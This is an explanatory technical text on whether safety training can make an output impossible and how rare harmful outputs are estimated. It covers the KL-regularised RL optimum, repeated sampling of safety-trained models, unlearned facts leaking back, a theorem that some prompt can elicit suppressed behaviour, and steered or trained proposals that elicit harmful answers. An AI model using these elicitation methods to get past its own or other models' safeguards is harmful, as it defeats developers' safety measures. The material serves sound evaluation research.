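The search also needs a reliable checker, because a judge's false positives can outnumber rare successes. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a formal proof, largely avoids this problem. But if the statement has no proof, no sample will pass, and someone who has seen only failures can't tell whether a proof is rare or doesn't exist.

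## Can training put an output out of reach?

Training an assistant to refuse harmful requests can make a harmful answer billions of times less likely, but not impossible, because the model's softmax still gives every token a nonzero probability. For one common kind of training, a formula gives the size of the reduction.

### The optimum of reward training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the original probability of an answer y, q(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. Training then tries to maximise

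Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

−β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms p(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 in general. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

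The objective is now β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q\*. Only the divergence depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*, so q\* is the optimum.

An exponential is never zero, so with finite rewards every answer that was possible before training is still possible at the optimum. Answers that had a probability of zero stay at zero.

Training changes the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(reward difference / β). If a harmful answer gets a reward of −1, a harmless one gets +1, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The table applies this reward gap to a behaviour that the original model showed 1% of the time. The last column assumes 10¹³ answers a month, as in the earlier estimate for Gemini, all to prompts of this kind.

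| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | New probability | Expected cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14% | 14 billion |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 200 |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a behaviour that would appear every few hours into one that nobody would ever see. This calculation assumes that the reward function scores every answer correctly. Suppose instead that it gives one harmful answer in a thousand the full reward of +1. Before training, those answers had a total probability of 1% × 0.001, or one in 100,000, and training doesn't lower it. With β = 0.1, the behaviour is then about 500,000 times more likely than the table shows, and a smaller β doesn't help.

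### Why training can stop short

In practice, training may not reach the optimum, and it makes the slowest progress on rare answers. Consider a single choice between a harmful token with probability p and a harmless one, with rewards of −1 and +1. The average reward is 1 − 2p, and its slope with respect to the harmful token's logit is −2p(1 − p). As with the log loss, this slope shrinks toward zero as the token becomes rare, so training lowers the logit more and more slowly.

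If each step changes the logits in proportion to this slope, 1/p grows by a roughly constant amount per step. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million then takes about a thousand times as many steps as reaching one in a thousand did. This estimate is rough because real optimisers rescale their steps, and a network that learns to refuse one request often refuses similar ones.

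Reinforcement learning also has to estimate the gradient from the model's own samples. In the reasoning experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each training step used 8 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 answers in total. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of showing some behaviour, that behaviour would appear about once in a thousand steps. In the other steps, training could affect it only indirectly.

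Best-of-N sampling, which needs no training steps, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that it closely matched the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence in tests on safety and summarisation. Suppose each draw has probability p of being harmful, and the reward function ranks every harmless answer above every harmful one. Best-of-N then returns a harmful answer only when all N draws are harmful, which has probability pᴺ. With p = 1% and N = 4, this is one in 100 million, which is again small but positive.

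### Asking a safety-trained model 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models to see how much harmful behaviour remained after real safety training. They used the requests as written, without jailbreaks. For each request, they compared the greedy answer with 10,000 samples at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

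| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo 3, that is a rise from one request to 56. How the models rank can also depend on the number of samples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 when there were few samples, but to more requests beyond 1,000 samples per request.

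The right-hand column shows how many requests had at least one hit, so a request counts the same whether one answer in 10,000 was harmful or half of them were. The measure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would have a hit even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

The result for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If its mistakes were equally likely on every request, it could have misjudged at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's answers, since a higher rate would have produced hits on more than 17.9% of requests. The same error rate would explain only a minority of the hits for the two larger Llama and Qwen models. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others.

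These models are small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and larger commercial assistants may have had more thorough safety training. The result is in the direction we would expect from the formula for reward training. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also say in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safety tuning can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it.

### Forgotten facts that come back

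Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or a copyrighted book, from a trained model. Researchers have often checked the result with greedy decoding, which can miss knowledge that the model still has. If a model answers "I don't know" 60% of the time and still names Harry Potter's best friends correctly 30% of the time, greedy decoding produces only "I don't know".

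Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that a Llama 2 model could still leak information about the Harry Potter books after other researchers had trained it to forget them. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Greedy decoding produced no leaks, but sampling did. They used the samples to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a leak for each question, and this limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual probabilities could be lower.

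They also tested several unlearning methods on a small model that had learned facts about invented authors. For one question, they sampled 1,024 answers after applying each method and measured how closely each matched the original. Some methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but very different spreads of answers under sampling.

To fix this, they add a term during unlearning that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on the material it should forget, so that nearly all the probability goes to one harmless answer. During decoding, they also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in an answer passes a threshold. In their tests, the training term alone brought the variety of answers about the forgotten material close to zero. But only the temperature change can remove an answer completely, because it switches the system to greedy decoding.

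### Does reinforcement learning shrink what a model can solve?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes new solutions possible in practice or only makes familiar ones more likely.

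At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, training can't reduce pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k samples. If the original model solves a problem with probability c, the trained model solves it with probability

c · exp(1/β) / [1 − c + c · exp(1/β)]

which is never below c. With β = 0.1, a success rate of one in a thousand becomes 96%. Every correct solution gains by the same factor, so the proportions among correct solutions don't change.

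Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another of their experiments, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

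*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) identified which questions each model solved at least once, usually in 1,024 to 16,384 attempts.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
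| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Even two identical models would differ on some questions, because a rare success may appear in one set of samples but not the other. These differences should favor each model equally often. Chance could easily produce the 16 and 23 in the last row, but not the 48 and 175 in the first.

Wu and colleagues point out that a "lost" question still has a positive probability of success. However, that probability can fall a long way. For maths questions that only the base model solved, they measured how likely each model was to write solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. On one competition, the perplexity of these solutions rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under the ProRL model. For a 1,000-token solution, that increase makes the exact text about 10⁹⁶ times less likely.

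### How a better model can solve fewer problems

The formula treats every question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose 80% of problems can be solved only by method A and 20% only by method B, and the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. At the start of training, it tries A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Training rewards A more often, so the model ends up trying B only once in 100,000 attempts.

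| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% solved | nearly 100% solved |
| After training | 80% solved | 80% solved |

This is only one possible explanation. Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and say that finding the cause would require changing one component at a time. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. When Yue and colleagues added a weak KL penalty, the single-attempt score hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

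Training on solutions from elsewhere seems to avoid much of the problem. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same dataset, either with reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on example solutions. Reinforcement learning lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks, while fine-tuning never had a net loss. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

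The slopes of the two objectives help explain the difference. For a correct token with probability p, the expected reward has a slope of p(1 − p) with respect to the token's logit, which is close to zero when p is one in a million. The log loss on an example solution has a slope of −(1 − p), which is steepest when p is small. An example can therefore quickly raise the probability of a step that the model would almost never have tried.

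### The case that training does expand reasoning

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can add abilities if it runs long enough, especially in areas where the base model is weak. Their method, ProRL, combines a KL penalty with periodic resets that make the current model the penalty's new reference. Under the formula, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After m ideal rounds, the result is proportional to p(y) exp(m · r(y)/β), which is what one round would produce with a penalty m times weaker. Resets can therefore make a very unlikely solution much more likely, but they don't change which texts are possible.

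The Invisible Leash paper, which shares several authors with ProRL, partly supports this argument. On three kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. But on a leg-counting task, the ProRL model solved 28% of the problems with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% to 40%.

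Another objection is that pass@k usually checks only the final answer. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of training encourages correct reasoning, which a score based on answers alone can miss. The problem is especially serious for the AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because 8,192 random guesses would have a 99.97% chance of including the right one. Wu and colleagues found that, with that many attempts at each of the 2024 problems, the base model solved 93.3% of them and an earlier ProRL model solved 83.3%. The base model's final answers were also more varied, which helps with lucky guesses, so the gap is weak evidence about reasoning.

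The rest of the evidence is harder to explain by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing every test. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that each model could solve. The base model gave at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model was mostly guessing when it succeeded.

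In these studies, reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already produce, with some gains and some losses. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would beat the base model at every k.

### Can a prompt undo the training?

The probabilities discussed so far are for a fixed prompt, but a user may be able to choose the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt makes a suppressed behaviour likely, however rare training has made it.

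Their theory gives every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. It treats the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

model = α · (badly behaved component) + (1 − α) · (well behaved component)

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The weight α is above zero.
- After any prompt, the average score of the badly behaved component is at most some negative number γ.
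- The two components remain distinguishable. When the bad component writes a text, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence averages more than some fixed number d, however long the text already is.

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After a text s, the odds that the bad component is in control equal the original odds, α/(1 − α), multiplied by the probability of s under the bad component and divided by its probability under the good one. A sentence that fits the bad component better raises these odds, on average by a factor of at least about eᵈ. For any small ε, there is therefore a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of at most

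[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / d sentences

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments with Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives a length of about one to seven sentences. If training reduced α by a further factor of e²⁰, as in the reward example, the length would increase by only 20/d sentences, or one to four.

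Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without ruling it out. Best-of-N sampling adds ln(N)/d sentences. With a few extra assumptions, a fixed instruction at the start of every conversation adds an amount proportional to the instruction's length. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may also help the attacker by raising d, which would shorten the prompt. In one comparison, the estimate of d was about five times higher for a safety-trained chat model than for the same model before that training.

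The theorem assumes much more than full support. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and writes each sentence independently, with a one-in-a-million chance that the sentence is harmful. Harmful sentences have a positive probability, but no prompt can make them more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no component that keeps misbehaving. If a component with weight α always misbehaved, a run of n harmful sentences would have a probability of at least α for every n. The actual probability is 10⁻⁶ⁿ, which falls below any fixed positive α when n is large enough.

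Real language models do respond to their prompts, so they are closer to the theory than this example is. But nobody can separate a model into the two components, so Wolf and colleagues used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They also acknowledge that behaviour is often too ambiguous for a single score per sentence, and that the guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long answer. A harmful sentence is easier to produce than a complete and correct set of instructions, which the model may be unable to write.

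The theorem also applies only to the model. A service can limit prompt length, although the estimates for Llama 2 suggest the limit would have to be very short. It can also run a separate filter on each answer before the user sees it, and a prompt that changes the model's behaviour doesn't necessarily get the answer past the filter.

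## How does importance sampling measure a rare behaviour?

Safety training can make a harmful answer rare, and the rarer it is, the more samples it takes to measure its probability. If we estimate an event's probability P by counting how often it occurs in N samples drawn directly from the model, the relative standard error is √((1 − P)/(NP)). Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100/P samples, which is a billion when P is one in ten million.

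Importance sampling can measure a rare behaviour with far fewer samples than drawing from the model directly. It draws texts from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference between the two distributions. Here the prompt is fixed and only the answer varies, although the same idea works with random prompts.

### The estimator

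Let p(y) be the probability of a text y under the model we want to measure and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the text has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The importance weight of a text is w(y) = p(y)/q(y). After drawing N texts from the proposal, the estimate is

estimated P = [w(y₁)h(y₁) + w(y₂)h(y₂) + … + w(y_N)h(y_N)] / N

If a text is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the original model, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Computing each probability takes only one scoring pass over the finished text.

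The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The average of w(y)h(y) over draws from the proposal is

Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y) = Σ p(y)h(y) = P

The q(y) cancels only where it is above zero, so the proposal must give a positive probability to every text the model can produce that has the property. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal must be able to produce every text the model can. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, because texts without the property add nothing to the sum.

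A proposal that is a language model with a softmax meets either condition automatically, but truncation can change that. If the proposal uses top-p, it can never produce some of the texts in the event, and the estimate leaves out their probability however many samples we draw. If the deployed system uses truncation, p(y) has to be the truncated probability, so texts that the system can't produce get a weight of zero.

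### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model writes exactly three tokens, and each is "b" with probability 0.001, whatever the others are. The event is that "b" appears at least once, so P = 1 − 0.999³ = 0.002997. The proposal raises the probability of "b" to 0.3 at every position.

| Number of "b"s | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
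| 0 | 0.997003 | 0.343 | 2.91 (not a hit) |
| 1 | 0.002994 | 0.441 | 0.00679 |
| 2 | 0.000003 | 0.189 | 0.0000159 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.027 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

In each row, the weight times the probability under the proposal equals the probability under the model. The products for the three rows with a "b" add up to 0.002997, as they should.

We can compare proposals by their relative variance, which is the variance of a single sample's contribution divided by P². It is (1 − P)/P for plain sampling, or about 333 here, and about 1.26 for the proposal. The number of samples needed for a standard error of 10% of P is 100 times the relative variance, so the proposal needs about 126 samples and plain sampling needs about 33,000.

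### What an ideal proposal would do

The best possible proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to the event:

q\*(y) = p(y)h(y)/P

Every sample is then a hit with a weight of exactly P, so a single draw gives P with no variance. But the formula for q\* contains P, the number we are trying to find.

In the three-token example, we can write down the ideal proposal. It gives "b" a probability of 0.334 at the first position. If "b" hasn't appeared yet, its probability rises to 0.500 at the second position and 1 at the third. Once "b" has appeared, its probability drops to the model's 0.001. The simpler proposal is somewhat less efficient because it keeps the probability of "b" at 0.3 regardless of the earlier tokens, which produces too many texts with no "b" and too many with two or three.

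In the paper on Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues split the variance of any proposal into two parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's samples that are hits, and let q(y | event) be the proposal's distribution among those hits. Inside the event, the weight of a text is (P/r) · q\*(y)/q(y | event). Squaring this, averaging it over the proposal's samples and subtracting P² gives

relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

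Here χ² is the average of [q\*(y)/q(y | event) − 1]² over the hits. The first term, event scarcity, is large when the proposal seldom produces a hit. The second, weight dispersion, is large when the proposal produces hits in the wrong proportions. A good proposal therefore makes the event common while preserving the relative frequencies of the different ways it can happen.

### A wrong answer that looks stable

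Suppose another proposal raises the probability of "b" to 0.99 at the first position and leaves the other two positions unchanged. It looks better than the earlier proposal because 99% of its samples are hits.

| Proposal | Share of hits | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.3% | 333 | 0 | 333 |
| "b" at 0.3 everywhere | 65.7% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
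| "b" at 0.99 in first position only | 99.0% | 0.01 | 22,210 | 22,210 |
| Ideal | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the event's probability comes from texts in which "b" first appears at the second or third position. The new proposal produces such a text only about once in 50,000 samples. Its other hits all begin with "b" and have a weight of 0.00101, so a batch of 1,000 samples usually gives an estimate of about 0.001, a third of the true value. The batch's standard error is only 0.3% of the estimate, and a second batch would very probably give nearly the same estimate.

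About one batch in 50 includes a text with a late "b". That text has a weight of 99.9 and raises the batch's estimate to about 0.1, which is 34 times too high. Because the proposal has full support, the estimator is unbiased, so the average over all batches is exactly right. That doesn't help someone who has only one batch and gets an estimate of 0.001.

If the proposal could never produce a late "b", the estimate would converge to 0.001. You can't tell from a batch of 1,000 whether the proposal can produce one.

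### Why weights are harder to control in long texts

Like the probability of a text, its weight is a product over tokens:

w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] · [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] · … 

Small differences between the model's and the proposal's probabilities multiply across steps. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely words at every step, and the proposal favours one of them, 60% to 40%, although the choice has nothing to do with the event. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25. The mean square of this factor is 0.25/0.6 + 0.25/0.4, or about 1.04, compared with 1 if the proposal had kept the model's probabilities. After 100 such steps, the mean square of the weight is about 59, and after 500 steps it is about 700 million. The estimate then depends heavily on a few samples with very large weights, and most batches don't contain any.

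The proposal therefore has to change the steps that lead to the event and leave the others unchanged. This is fairly easy for a single rare word but harder for a harmful answer, which can begin in many ways and go wrong at many points. The right change at each point depends on what the model has already written.

### How many samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general estimate of how many samples are needed. For a rare event, roughly exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient, where D is the KL divergence of the proposal q from the ideal proposal q\*. This divergence is the average of ln[q\*(y)/q(y)] over texts y drawn from q\*.

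Plain sampling is a simple check. The ratio of q\*(y) to p(y) is 1/P for every text in the event, so D = ln(1/P) and exp(D) = 1/P, the expected number of draws until the first hit. For the proposal with "b" at 0.3 everywhere, exp(D) is only about 2. Divergences add up over tokens, so if the proposal departs from the ideal by a similar amount at every step, the required number of samples grows exponentially with text length.

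The result comes with a condition. With exp(D + t) samples, for any t ≥ 0, the average relative error is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2√(probability that ln[q\*(y)/q(y)] exceeds D + t/2)

where y is drawn from q\*. The bound is useful when the log ratio stays close to its average, as it often does in large systems. A matching bound says that exp(D − t) samples will probably give an estimate that is too low, again if the log ratio is concentrated around D.

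The flawed proposal doesn't satisfy this condition. Its log ratio is about −1.1 for texts that begin with "b" and 10.4 for the others. The average is 6.6, which gives exp(D) of about 720, but a batch of 720 samples misses every late "b" more than 98% of the time. The bound becomes useful only above about 1.5 million samples, where t is large enough to account for the log ratio of 10.4. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) revisits these bounds and aims to close a gap in the approach with a simple necessary and sufficient condition for the estimate to converge.

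In practice, people can't calculate D because it depends on the event they are trying to measure. They usually estimate the variance from the samples and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is flawed. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the test will very probably indicate convergence, and that size depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. Their bound on this size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but they also show the failure in a small example. The proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin, the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the correct answer is known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million, even where the actual error was large.

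They suggest looking at the largest weight as a share of the sum of all the weights, averaged over repeated batches. If this share is below, say, 1%, no single sample dominates. This test works better in their examples, but they also give a case in which it fails. Half of the target's probability lies on a single point that the proposal reaches once in N draws, and the other points all have equal weights. With many fewer than N samples, the proposal will probably miss that point, so all the observed weights will be equal. The flawed proposal also passes the test, because the largest weight among the roughly 990 hits in a typical batch is about 0.1% of the total. No test that uses only the weights of the samples can detect a kind of hit that hasn't appeared yet.

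### Estimating how often an assistant gives harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the same models and harmful requests that they had sampled 10,000 times, so they could compare the estimates with those counts. Their proposal was the model being tested, with its internal activations shifted towards the behaviour. A stronger shift gives more hits, but it also takes the proposal further from the original model and makes the weights more uneven.

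Two refinements bring the proposal back towards the model. One mixes the two distributions at every token:

q(next token) = (1 − α) · shifted(next token) + α · model(next token)

No token's factor in the weight can then exceed 1/α. The other refinement uses the shifted model only for the first few tokens of the answer and the original model for the rest. After the switch, every factor is 1, so the weight stops changing. In the example with the irrelevant 60-to-40 preference, switching back after 10 of the 100 tokens would lower the mean square of the weight from 59 to 1.5.

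Early switching suits a behaviour that depends on the first few words, such as whether an answer begins with a refusal. It can do badly if the model sometimes starts with a refusal and then complies anyway, because the shifted model rarely writes that refusal, so texts that contain it get large weights. Mixing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mixing the flawed three-token proposal with the model in equal parts lowers its relative variance from 22,210 to about 440, which is still worse than plain sampling.

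Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point that give the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal, the same quantity that sets the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result. Only one part of that divergence depends on the settings, the average of −ln q(y) over texts drawn from q\*. They can't draw from q\*, so they estimate this average by importance sampling. They generate answers with randomly chosen settings, keep those that the judge classifies as harmful, weight them by their probability under the original model, and pick the settings that make these weighted answers most probable. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. Evaluating each combination takes only a scoring pass, with no new samples. They use 10% of the requests to choose the settings and then apply one proposal to all of them.

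For most requests, the estimate from 1,000 samples agreed with the count from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, the chance of seeing at least one hit in 500 plain samples is about 5%.

They also tested it on two models, using 20 ordinary questions per trait that might lead a model to invent facts or tell users what they want to hear. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

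The comparison is weakest for the rarest behaviours, where the method would be most useful. If 10,000 plain samples contain one hit, the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a range of more than 200-fold. If they contain none, there is nothing to compare with, and Angell and colleagues left those requests out. Some of their estimates are far too low for any count to confirm, such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request. That could be correct, or the proposal could have missed the most likely route to a harmful answer, as in the three-token example. Qwen2.5 got an estimate of exactly zero for the same request, which means only that no hit turned up, not that a harmful answer is impossible.

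The method also needs access to the model's weights to build the proposal, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants. It inherits the judge's mistakes, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough misaligned model could do harm that the judge doesn't recognise. They tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first. For a reasoning model, the importance weight would include a factor for every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer.

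### Training a model to be the proposal

Building the shifted model requires examples of the behaviour, and choosing its settings requires hits. Nobody has either for an event with a probability of one in a billion. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call Iterative Unalignment, which uses a copy of the model as the proposal and trains the copy's weights until the event is common. Changing the weights affects the probabilities at every step and in every context, so the copy can learn to act differently depending on what it has already written.

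At first, training uses a surrogate, a score that varies smoothly with the model's probabilities, because nearly every sample misses the event and all misses would otherwise count the same. If the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the text, the surrogate is the token's log probability, averaged over all positions. It rises whenever the token becomes more likely, even if the token never appears in the sample.

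The surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly, but leaving out part of the event is worse than including too much. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate that rewards any delete command also favours many harmless attempts, in which the agent lacks the permissions. These waste samples but don't distort the estimate, because they count as zero. If the surrogate instead leaves out one way of causing the damage, the copy may produce outputs of that kind so rarely that they cause the same problem as the late "b".

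Left to itself, the surrogate would drive the copy towards a few easy ways of producing the event. Training therefore maximises

average surrogate − λ · (average sum over steps of the KL divergence of the copy from the model)

This penalty is a reverse KL divergence, the same kind as in reward training, computed over the whole vocabulary at each step. It therefore penalises the copy for giving a token much more probability than the model does.

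Although χ² is what appears in the variance, training penalises the reverse KL divergence instead, because the penalty has to be estimated from the copy's own samples. The largest contributions to χ² come from ways of producing the event that the copy hardly ever samples, so the estimate is least reliable when the mismatch is largest. In a typical batch from the flawed three-token proposal, all the hits have the same weight, so the estimated χ² would be zero. The largest contributions to the reverse KL divergence come from texts the copy produces often, which do appear in its samples. If the copy matches the ideal proportions within the event, both measures of mismatch there are zero.

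The strength λ changes during training. If it is too small, the copy collapses onto a few texts and the estimate is far too low. If it is too large, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues adjust it using the effective sample size, which they compute as a share of the batch of n samples:

(sum of the weights)² / [n · (sum of the squared weights)]

This share is 1 if all the weights are equal and 1/n if a single weight dominates. λ goes up when the share is below a target and down when it is above. Until 10% of the samples are hits, the share is calculated over the whole batch, with a very loose target of 0.5%. After that, it is calculated over only the hits, with a target of 10%. Like the tests based on weights, the effective sample size can look good while a whole class of hits is missing, and Yang and colleagues use it only as a rough guide.

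In their main experiments, they trained the copy for 300 steps, with 128 texts per step. They then froze it and drew fresh texts to estimate P with exact weights. An error in the surrogate or the penalty can therefore make the estimate noisy but can't bias it.

### Checking an estimate of one in a billion

To check such estimates, we need events whose probabilities we already know. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ texts to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using a different estimator, which works when the event is the appearance of a given token.

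If the token v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position. Given the text before position t, the chance that v comes next is p(v | earlier tokens), which the model computes anyway. So instead of waiting for v to appear, they add up these chances:

first-hit estimate = the sum of p(v | earlier tokens) over all positions before and including the first v

The average of this sum over plain samples from the model is exactly P, because the event can be written as a sum of indicators, one for each position where the first v could be. Given the earlier tokens, each indicator has expected value p(v | earlier tokens) if v hasn't appeared yet and zero if it has.

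In the three-token example, a text with no "b" in its first two positions gives 0.003. A text with its first "b" at position two gives 0.002, and one that starts with "b" gives 0.001. The average is 0.002997. Nearly every sample gives the same value, so the relative variance is only about 0.0006, compared with 333 for counting hits. In a real model, the token's probability changes with context, so the variance is higher, but every text still contributes to the estimate. A single text also provides an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

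Each setting used about a million texts. In 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small, the rarest token had a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the standard error was 0.74%. In 10-token texts by a Gemma 2 model, the standard error was 1.32% for a token with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

The first-hit estimator works only because the model outputs the probability of the one token that completes the event. There is no such probability for an event like "the judge calls this answer harmful", so Yang and colleagues used the estimator only for the reference values and gave Iterative Unalignment just hits and misses.

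### Results down to one in a billion

Tests of the method covered 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (about 2.6 billion). In 246 events, a given token had to appear, and in 63, a simple classifier had to rate the text as profane with confidence above a chosen level. The other 10 required three given tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order.

They judged each method by how many samples it needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. They avoided the mean squared error because it depends heavily on very rare, very large overestimates. An estimator that is nearly always too low can have a very small measured error until one of those overestimates occurs. The table gives results for 10-token texts by GPT-2 Small. The last column takes the training of the copy into account, and the first row is a geometric mean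 over ten tokens.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after training | Total cost reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

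For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, importance sampling reduced total computation by a factor of more than 800 at every reported text length and level of accuracy. For 50-token texts, the estimated computing time on one graphics processor was 37 minutes, including training, compared with more than 24 days for plain sampling. With only 128 samples from a trained copy, 95% of estimates for the 60 GPT-2 events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

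The texts were also fairly natural. For the event that "the", "was" and "village" all appear, one read "Once upon a time, the village was fooling itself." Naturalness matters for the estimate because a copy that produced the words only in gibberish would miss the texts that the original model is most likely to write.

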